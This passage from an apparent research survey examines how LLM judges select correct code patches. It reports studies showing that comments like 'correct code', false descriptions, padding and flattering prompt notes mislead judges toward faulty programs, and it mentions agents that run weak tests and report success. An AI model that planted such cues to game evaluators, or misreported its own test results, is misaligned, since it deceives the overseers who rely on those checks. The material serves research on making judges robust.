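To test whether missing context limits the judge, Sunkaraneni and colleagues used the same patches from Qwen3.6-27B throughout and varied only the information given to the judge. The same model judged the patches, first from the issue and diffs alone and then with information from the repository.

| Measure | Issue and diffs only | With repository context |
|---|---|---|
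| Ties on correct-faulty pairs | 32% | 33% |
| Accuracy when the judge chose a winner | 56% | 63% |
| Edge | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Issues solved | 67.0% | 69.6% |
| Reported recovery | 24% | 40% |

The edge combines the first two rows. If τ is the share of ties and a is the accuracy on the remaining pairs, then

$$\hat{\sigma} = (1-\tau)\left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

With repository context, for example, the edge is 0.67 × 0.13, or about 0.09. If each tie counts as half a success, the judge was right on 54% of pairs without the context and 59% with it. The context made the judge's choices more accurate but didn't make it choose a winner more often. It also helped solve 13 more issues and made each judgment considerably slower.

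The recovery figures are less certain than the rise in solved issues. They imply that random choice would solve about 63.2% of the issues, but elsewhere the paper reports an average of 66.4% for Qwen3.6-27B's patches. With 66.4% as the baseline, recovery would be 5% without the context and 25% with it. The two analyses may have used different versions of the pool. Either way, context helped this judge, which had almost no ability to rank patches without it.

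Factors other than context also mattered. The separate round robin reached 72.3% on patches by the same model, well above both results here. On contest programs, which need no repository, a related Qwen judge had an edge of 0.18.

### V1 on real issues

Singh and colleagues compared pairwise and pointwise judging on the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight patches per issue with mini-SWE-agent and then judged them using only the issue and the diffs.

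| Method | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| First patch | 26.3% |
| Separate scores | 28.3% |
| Pairwise comparison (V1-Infer) | 33.3% |

Comparing patches solved 15 more issues than scoring them separately, which solved only six more than taking the first patch. Singh and colleagues attribute the difference to cases where one patch fixes the cause of a bug and another only hides its symptoms, which they say is hard to notice when reading either patch alone.

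V1-Infer used more ratings per candidate than separate scoring, as it did in the contest experiments. The size of its advantage is also uncertain, because it led by only 1.3 points when Kwok and colleagues tested both methods on the same benchmark.

### Reading the agent's log

A judge can read the log of an agent's run as well as the final patch. The log contains the agent's commands and their output, so it gives the judge evidence from execution even though the judge runs nothing itself. For example, the judge can see that the agent wrote a script to reproduce the bug, ran it before and after the change, and no longer got the error. LLM-as-a-Verifier has the same advantage when it compares agent runs.

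However, the log contains only what the agent chose to run. In the timeout example, an agent that wrote patch A might test that the function returns 0 and report success without opening a connection. An agent that misunderstands an issue can write a test that repeats the misunderstanding, so a passing test in the log is weaker evidence than a passing hidden test.

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained a pointwise scorer to predict, "yes" or "no", whether the agent resolved the issue. The scorer takes the log of one complete run, including tool outputs, followed by the final patch. Its score is the probability of "yes" relative to "no", which avoids most of the ties that limited the yes-or-no critics.

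Shum and colleagues call this method "execution-free" because the scorer needs no environment to run code. They trained the scorer on about 100,000 runs from roughly 170 repositories, using tests to label each run as resolved or unresolved. With 32 runs per issue on SWE-bench Verified, choosing the run with the highest score raised the share of issues resolved from 51.6% to 62.0% for Qwen3-Coder-Flash and from 67.0% to 74.6% for the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max.

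The scorer needed a lot of training data. With fewer than 5,000 examples, selection could get worse as the pool grew, because each added run was another chance for a faulty one to mistakenly get the highest score and be selected.

It also needed a long context window, which is the amount of text a model can read at once. The table shows results for Qwen3-Coder-Max.

| Context window (tokens) | Runs that fit | Issues solved with 32 runs |
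|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.5% | 66.8% |
| 32,000 | 12.5% | 67.4% |
| 64,000 | 88.3% | 70.6% |
| 128,000 | 99.5% | 73.0% |
| 256,000 | 100% | 74.4% |

A run that doesn't fit in the scorer's context window gets no score, so the system can't select it even if its patch is correct. Long runs tend to come from difficult issues, where a correct patch is especially valuable. Earlier scorers typically had windows of about 32,000 tokens, and at that size selecting among runs was hardly better than making a single attempt.

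### Trained scorers and generated tests

Shum and colleagues also compared their scorer with methods that run code and with earlier scorers that read logs. Agentless and the execution-based part of DeepSWE have a model write tests for the issue, run those tests on every patch and favour the patches that pass the most. SWE-Gym and the other part of DeepSWE read logs.

| Selector | Evidence | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Max |
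|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | None | 51.6% | 67.0% |
| Agentless | Generated tests | 52.6% | 65.0% |
| DeepSWE, execution-based | Generated tests | 54.6% | 67.6% |
| SWE-Gym | Log | 51.2% | 65.4% |
| DeepSWE, execution-free | Log and patch | 53.2% | 66.2% |
| SWE-RM | Log and patch | 62.0% | 74.6% |

Running code helped little when a model had to write the tests. Generated tests can be wrong, and patches that pass the same number of tests tie. The logs already contain results from the agents' own tests, so this doesn't mean that reading is better than running code in general.

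The two earlier scorers also read logs and did no better than the generated tests, so the table does not show that a log is enough by itself either. SWE-RM had a longer window and far more training data than SWE-Gym, which was trained on 2,636 runs. SWE-RM's training data also included runs by the two Qwen models in the table. Its lead over the next-best selector was smaller on runs by another model, OpenHands-LM-32B (48.8% against 44.6%).

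Another result from the study supports measuring selection directly, because better ranking across the benchmark did not mean better selection, as with chat answers. Two early versions of the scorer improved selection by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points, but one was 9.5 percentage points more likely to rank a resolved run above an unresolved one across the whole benchmark.

Shum and colleagues did not test a pairwise version. They reported a gain of 7.6 points for Qwen3-Coder-Max, while Sunkaraneni and colleagues gained 8.0 points over the average patch from GPT-5.4 nano. We can't tell from these gains which method is better, because the first study chose among 32 runs and the second among eight patches.

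### Tournaments over summaries

Comparing two complete logs requires fitting both into one prompt, and most of that text has no bearing on which patch is correct. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute for Agentic Coding*, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) first had a model write a structured summary of each run's main hypotheses, decisions, progress and failures. The judge then compared summaries in small groups, and the winner of each group advanced until one run remained.

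The main setup was a single-elimination tournament among sixteen runs, with eight votes per match. Both models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, selected runs more accurately from summaries than from full logs on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench.

SWE-RM did improve when it could read longer logs, but it read one run at a time and had learned from thousands of labelled logs which details matter. The judge used by Kim and colleagues had no such training and had to read several runs together. Summaries can also mislead a judge when an agent wrongly concludes that its patch works, because the summary may repeat that conclusion and leave out the output that would have exposed the mistake.

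Kim and colleagues also found that pairs worked better than groups of four, eight or sixteen. This may be partly because comparing in pairs uses more votes in total. With eight votes per group, comparing all sixteen runs at once takes eight calls, groups of four take 40, and pairs take 120. More votes per match also improved the results.

The complete method uses the tournament to find the four best summaries, gives them to sixteen new runs as advice, and holds a second tournament among the new runs. On SWE-bench Verified, this raised Claude Opus 4.5 from 70.9% to 77.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 72.3% to 76.6%. A blog post about the paper, also titled *Scaling Test-Time Compute for Agentic Coding* (2026), reports a gain of 5–6 points from the tournament alone. If so, the new runs added little on this benchmark. The estimate is approximate, though, because some of the post's other figures differ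 slightly from the paper's.

Gains are smaller when the pool is small. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes an open-weight model that used a pivot tournament to choose among three of its own runs per issue. Selection added 1.1 points on SWE-bench Verified, 2.4 on the harder SWE-bench Pro and 1.9 on a version with several programming languages. With only three runs, the opening circle already compares every pair, so the pivot stage adds no new pairs and the tournament amounts to a round robin of three comparisons.

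## Features of code that mislead the judge

A judge that works from text alone also reads parts of a program that don't affect the program's output, such as comments and variable names. If every candidate shares such a feature, the judge may become stricter or more lenient without changing which program it chooses. If the candidates differ, the feature can lead it to choose the wrong one, for example when a faulty program has a confidently worded comment and the correct program has none.

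### Comments, names and padding

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, measured these effects on pointwise judges. For each of five programming languages, they took 200 beginner-level contest problems, each with one correct and one faulty program by human programmers, and removed all comments. They then made one change at a time and asked six models only whether each program was correct. The table shows the percentage of Python programs that two of the judges accepted.

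| Change to the program | GPT-4o, correct programs | GPT-4o, faulty programs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correct programs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, faulty programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7 | 36.9 | 64.2 | 19.3 |
| Comment saying "correct code" | 92.2 | 49.0 | 82.8 | 34.7 |
| Comment crediting an expert | 84.6 | 39.2 | 63.2 | 18.7 |
| Comment blaming a beginner | 79.6 | 29.0 | 53.2 | 13.2 |
| Comments describing the code wrongly | 60.5 | 17.5 | 48.7 | 14.5 |
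| Variables renamed to 24 random letters | 87.3 | 44.6 | 73.0 | 31.0 |
| One unused function added | 77.7 | 32.8 | 60.7 | 19.8 |

Adding the comment "correct code" made both judges accept more programs, both correct and faulty. Llama 3.1 70B was even more susceptible. With the comment, it accepted 83% of the correct Python programs instead of 49%, and 42% of the faulty ones instead of 17%. Comments that described the code wrongly greatly increased rejections. In one example, the judge repeated the false description in its reasoning and used it to reject a correct program. By contrast, when a comment praised a program, the judge could reason soundly about the code and still reach the wrong verdict.

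These figures show what the comments would do to a selector. Let a be the share of correct programs that a judge accepts and f the share of faulty ones. If the system has one program of each kind and breaks ties at random, it picks the correct one with probability

$$\frac{a + (1 - f)}{2}$$

GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge is 74% on unmodified Python programs. It falls to 68% when only the faulty programs contain the words "correct code", and to 62% when only the correct programs contain misleading comments. When every program contains "correct code", accuracy is 72%, so most of the drop comes from marking some candidates and not others.

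Random variable names usually made the judges more lenient, even though they make code harder for people to read. In a further test with Gemini 2.0 Flash, random one-letter names made the judge slightly stricter, while names of two or more letters made it more lenient, increasingly so as they got longer. Moon and colleagues suggest that judges treat long names as a sign of sophistication. Another possibility is that meaningful names help judges notice when code departs from its purpose, so judges miss more faults without them.

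Adding one unused function had no consistent effect on verdicts, but adding eight did. The eight functions made the Python programs more than five times as long, and Gemini 2.0 Flash then accepted 89% of the correct programs, up from 80%, and 53% of the faulty ones, up from 37%. The padded programs also looked more elaborate, so the increases could be due to length, apparent thoroughness or both. Moon and colleagues did not vary indentation or spacing.

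In their 2025 study, Crupi and colleagues also took 332 functions that GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had both correctly accepted, and made one edit to each that did not change its behaviour, such as replacing a `for` loop with a `while` loop or swapping two independent statements. GPT-4-turbo then rejected 21% of the Java functions and 36% of the Python ones. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, because a set of programs that two judges have accepted will include some that were accepted by luck.

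### Bias in the Loop

In their 2026 audit, Zhao and colleagues also tested how pairwise judges respond to irrelevant descriptions of the programs. They left the code unchanged and added to the prompt a short note describing the first program and, usually, the second. One of the eleven notes called the first program "a refined revision edited for clarity and correctness" and the second an unrefined draft. The judges saw each pair in both orders, so the correct program came first in one and second in the other, but the note always favoured or described whichever program came first.

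The table shows how often the judges chose the first program, calculated from the published accuracy on pairs of newly written programs. A judge that was always right would choose it 50% of the time.

| Note about the first program | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No note | 46% | 58% |
| Confident, constructive tone | 55% | 92% |
| Refined revision of the other program | 56% | 85% |
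| Follows an expert handbook | 50% | 77% |
| Gives step-by-step reasoning | 52% | 71% |
| Written by the well-known model AlphaCode2 | 47% | 64% |
| Written by the judge's own model family | 47% | 59% |
| In a style that 90% of developers preferred | 43% | 56% |
| Rich formatting and engaging trivia | 42% | 52% |
| Focuses on the final answer, with brief or noisy reasoning | 47% | 46% |
| From "minority groups" | 43% | 45% |
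| Extended and highly detailed | 39% | 29% |

The notes changed which program the judges preferred but did not make them more accurate. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B was right 92.6% of the time when the note about a confident tone described the correct program, and 8.4% of the time when it described the faulty one. The average, 50.5%, is slightly below the 52.6% this judge achieved without a note. The same note had a similar effect on bug fixes and unit tests.

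Qwen3-4B was less easily misled, except on hard pairs. When a faulty program was labelled as refined, the model's accuracy fell from 91.8% to 89.3% on easy pairs, but from 52.1% to 37.7% on hard ones. These figures exclude pairs on which it gave no verdict.

A biased judge can also look more reliable. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B repeated its verdict on 86% of pairs with the note about tone and 59% without it. Agreement between repeated calls can therefore mean that the judge is responding to the same irrelevant cue each time.

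Some notes make claims about a program's length or formatting without changing either. Calling a program long and detailed made both judges less likely to choose it, whereas the padding added by Moon and colleagues made a judge more lenient. Testing a claim about length is evidently not a reliable way to measure the effect of length itself.

Zhao and colleagues also report results for a GPT model, tested only with the correct program first, but these should not count as separate evidence because they probably contain an error. The GPT model's accuracy on newly written programs is exactly 12.48 percentage points above that of Qwen3-4B with every note and without one. The difference is always 8.50 points on bug fixes and 19.03 on unit tests. Two models tested separately would not differ by a constant amount, to two decimal places, under all twelve conditions on each task.

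### Authorship and self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own output. Crupi and colleagues looked for it by having eight models score 1,221 Java and 1,091 Python functions, one at a time, that the same models had written. For each pairing of judge and code-writing model, they took the share of functions the judge accepted and subtracted the share that passed the tests, so a positive result means the judge was too generous.

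Only GPT-4-turbo favoured its own code. It overestimated the pass rate of its own Java functions by 41 percentage points and that of other models' functions by 19 to 35 points. The difference was statistically significant, but its effect size was negligible, with or without models from the same family in the comparison. The other judges showed no clear preference for their own code. GPT-3.5-turbo, for example, overestimated its own functions by 13 points and those of CodeLlama 7B by 14.

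All the judges appeared much harsher on code by human programmers, partly because of how harshness was measured. The human functions were the benchmark's reference solutions. If they all pass the tests, a judge can underestimate but never overestimate them. GPT-4-turbo's score of −47 points would then mean it rejected 47% of them, compared with 28% of all correct Java functions. Even that gap may not reflect a bias against human code, because the reference solutions include answers to tasks that the models failed to solve.

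Authorship labels can bias a judge even when it has no preference for its own work. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models assess sets of story constraints, which carry no writing style. Self-preference disappeared when authorship was hidden. With labels added, judges gave higher scores to sets labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another model's, regardless of which model had chosen them. On code, however, the note about the judge's own model family barely changed the pairwise verdicts in the audit by Zhao and colleagues.

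If one model writes all the candidates, self-preference applies to every one of them and is unlikely to decide the winner. It matters more when the candidates come from different models, as when several models each attempt the same software issue.

### How judges and developers differ

In their 2026 study of developers' preferences, Mittal and colleagues also compared how judges and developers weigh different qualities of code. They tested 13 judges on about 500 pairs from each of three settings (code completions, requested edits and chat answers with code). They did not edit the code to isolate any single property.

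The analysis had three steps. GPT-4o listed differences between sample pairs, three engineers explained their own choices on others, and a language model merged the results into ten qualities per setting. GPT-5.1 then marked which answer in each pair had more of each quality, or whether they were equal. Finally, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the developers' choices and another to each judge's choices:

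$$\log \frac{P(\text{A chosen})}{P(\text{B chosen})} = \beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i s_i$$

Here sᵢ is 1 if A has more of quality i, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal, and β₀ is a constant. The weight βᵢ shows how strongly the quality predicts a choice, so the difference between a judge's weight and the developers' weight measures how much they disagree about that quality.

When the researchers pooled the judges, they found significant gaps between judges and developers in the weight given to eight qualities. In chat answers, judges gave more weight than developers did to detailed explanations of the code, and less to solutions that drew on knowledge of the field. GPT-5's weight on explanation was 0.355 higher than the developers', so a fuller explanation multiplied GPT-5's odds of choosing an answer by 1.43 times (e^0.355) as much as it multiplied the developers' odds.

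In code completions, judges put more weight on whether the code was functional and logical, and less on whether it was explicit and clear. For one completion task, a developer chose code that wrote out the result for the first day of a price series. Five of the eight judges with consistent verdicts preferred a version that left this case to the loop. Judges also tended to undervalue clarity in requested edits, although one specialised judge, Skywork Critic, overvalued it.

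The best judge in each setting matched the developer's choice on 56% to 68% of the pairs where its verdict didn't depend on the order of the two candidates. On a sample of 30 examples per setting, the majority view of human annotators matched the developer's choice 67% to 83% of the time.

Giving extra weight to functional code helps a judge select correct programs, but a preference for long explanations could lead it to choose a faulty program with a persuasive explanation. The study can't establish that the explanations caused the judges' choices, because answers with fuller explanations may differ in other ways.

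### Does comparison amplify bias?

*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) argues that surface features influence a judge more when it compares answers than when it scores them one at a time. A judge given two answers together can easily detect that one is longer or sounds more confident, and may choose on that basis instead of checking whether each answer does what the task requires. When both seem equally good on substance, the surface difference decides the choice. Surface differences can also decide which of two separately scored answers ranks higher, so the argument depends on whether comparison gives surface features more weight relative to substance.

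Jeong and colleagues tested this on general instructions, not code. In one set of 319 pairs, each pair had one answer that followed the instruction and one that looked better but did not. A second set had 358 ordinary pairs of chat answers. The researchers used expected scores when scoring answers separately, so ties do not explain the results. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Judge | Misleading pairs, separate scores | Misleading pairs, comparison | Ordinary pairs, separate scores | Ordinary pairs, comparison |
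|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4 | 36.1 | 75.7 | 88.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 91.9 | 96.1 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 88.6 | 95.8 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 90.2 | 93.9 |

All four judges did worse on misleading pairs when they compared the two programs than when they scored each one separately, but better on ordinary pairs. The disadvantage on misleading pairs shrank from 16 points for the weakest judge to two for the strongest. The researchers also read 100 wrong pairwise verdicts. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described the worse answer's weakness before choosing that answer.

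The opposing argument is that a judge shown only one plausible program has no reason to doubt it. Results on code support this. GPT-4-turbo accepted half of the faulty Java functions it read alone, and on CodeJudgeBench, comparing programs was more accurate than scoring them separately when the judge evaluated each program once. Candidates sampled from a model are not usually written to fool a judge, so pairs of them probably resemble the ordinary pairs more than the misleading ones.

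None of these results on code shows whether comparison increases the effect of a particular surface feature, because none tests the same edit, judge and programs in both formats. The closest available comparison is between the experiments by Moon and colleagues and those by Zhao and colleagues. When only the faulty Python program contained the words "correct code", judges that assessed each program separately picked the correct one 4 to 13 percentage points less often, depending on the judge. When the notes about tone or refinement described the faulty program, the pairwise accuracy of Qwen3-4B fell by 9 to 10 points, which is within that range. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B fell by 27 to 36 points, but this judge was close to guessing even without a note.

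These figures neither confirm nor rule out amplification, because the judges, programs and wording all differed. They do support part of Jeong and colleagues' argument, because surface cues had the most influence on hard pairs, where the judge had the least evidence about correctness. The same could be true when programs are scored separately.

### Remedies and their effects

Telling the judge to consider only correctness is not enough to prevent bias. Moon and colleagues used such a prompt throughout, and all six judges were still biased. Mittal and colleagues included instructions to ignore length, order and the assistants' names, but position bias remained. Neither study ran the same prompt without these instructions, so the instructions may have reduced bias by an unknown amount.

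Removing comments before judging works better because it removes the misleading cue. The unmodified programs in the experiment by Moon and colleagues had no comments, so stripping the misleading ones would bring GPT-4o's acceptance of correct Python programs back up from 60.5% to 84.7%. Removing comments seems to do little harm, since it lowered average accuracy on CodeJudgeBench by only one point. A system can also delete functions that the program never calls.

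Renaming variables is a less attractive way to normalise code. It makes candidates look alike, but random names also made judges miss more faults. When the variables in every Python program are renamed, the chance of choosing a correct program over a faulty one, calculated with the formula above, falls by 1 to 4 percentage points for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Moon and colleagues also had Gemini 2.0 Flash write test cases and then trace each Python program on them without running it. This roughly halved the average effect of the changes on faulty programs, from 8.4 to 4.1 points, and reduced it on correct ones from 5.2 to 4.2. But average accuracy on unmodified programs fell from 71.6% to 66.8%. This loss outweighed the reduction in bias, since the ordinary prompt would select more accurately even if only the faulty program contained the words "correct code" (66% against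 63%).

Crupi and colleagues measured only a small self-preference effect, so avoiding it is a weak reason to use a judge from another model family. A better reason is that such a judge may make different mistakes. Hiding the names of the models that wrote the candidates is easy and worthwhile with any judge.

Jeong and colleagues propose PREPAIR, a procedure in which the judge analyses each answer alone and then compares the two using both analyses. On the misleading pairs, it raised GPT-4o mini's pairwise accuracy from 68.0% to 78.1%, which matched the model's accuracy when scoring answers separately. GPT-4o improved only from 85.9% to 86.2%. On a different set of ordinary chat answers, the effect ranged from a loss of 3.1 points to a gain of 0.7 across four judges. For a pool of sixteen programs, the procedure would add sixteen analyses, which the system could reuse in every comparison.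 An analysis of a single program could still repeat a false comment, so a system using PREPAIR on code should strip the comments first.
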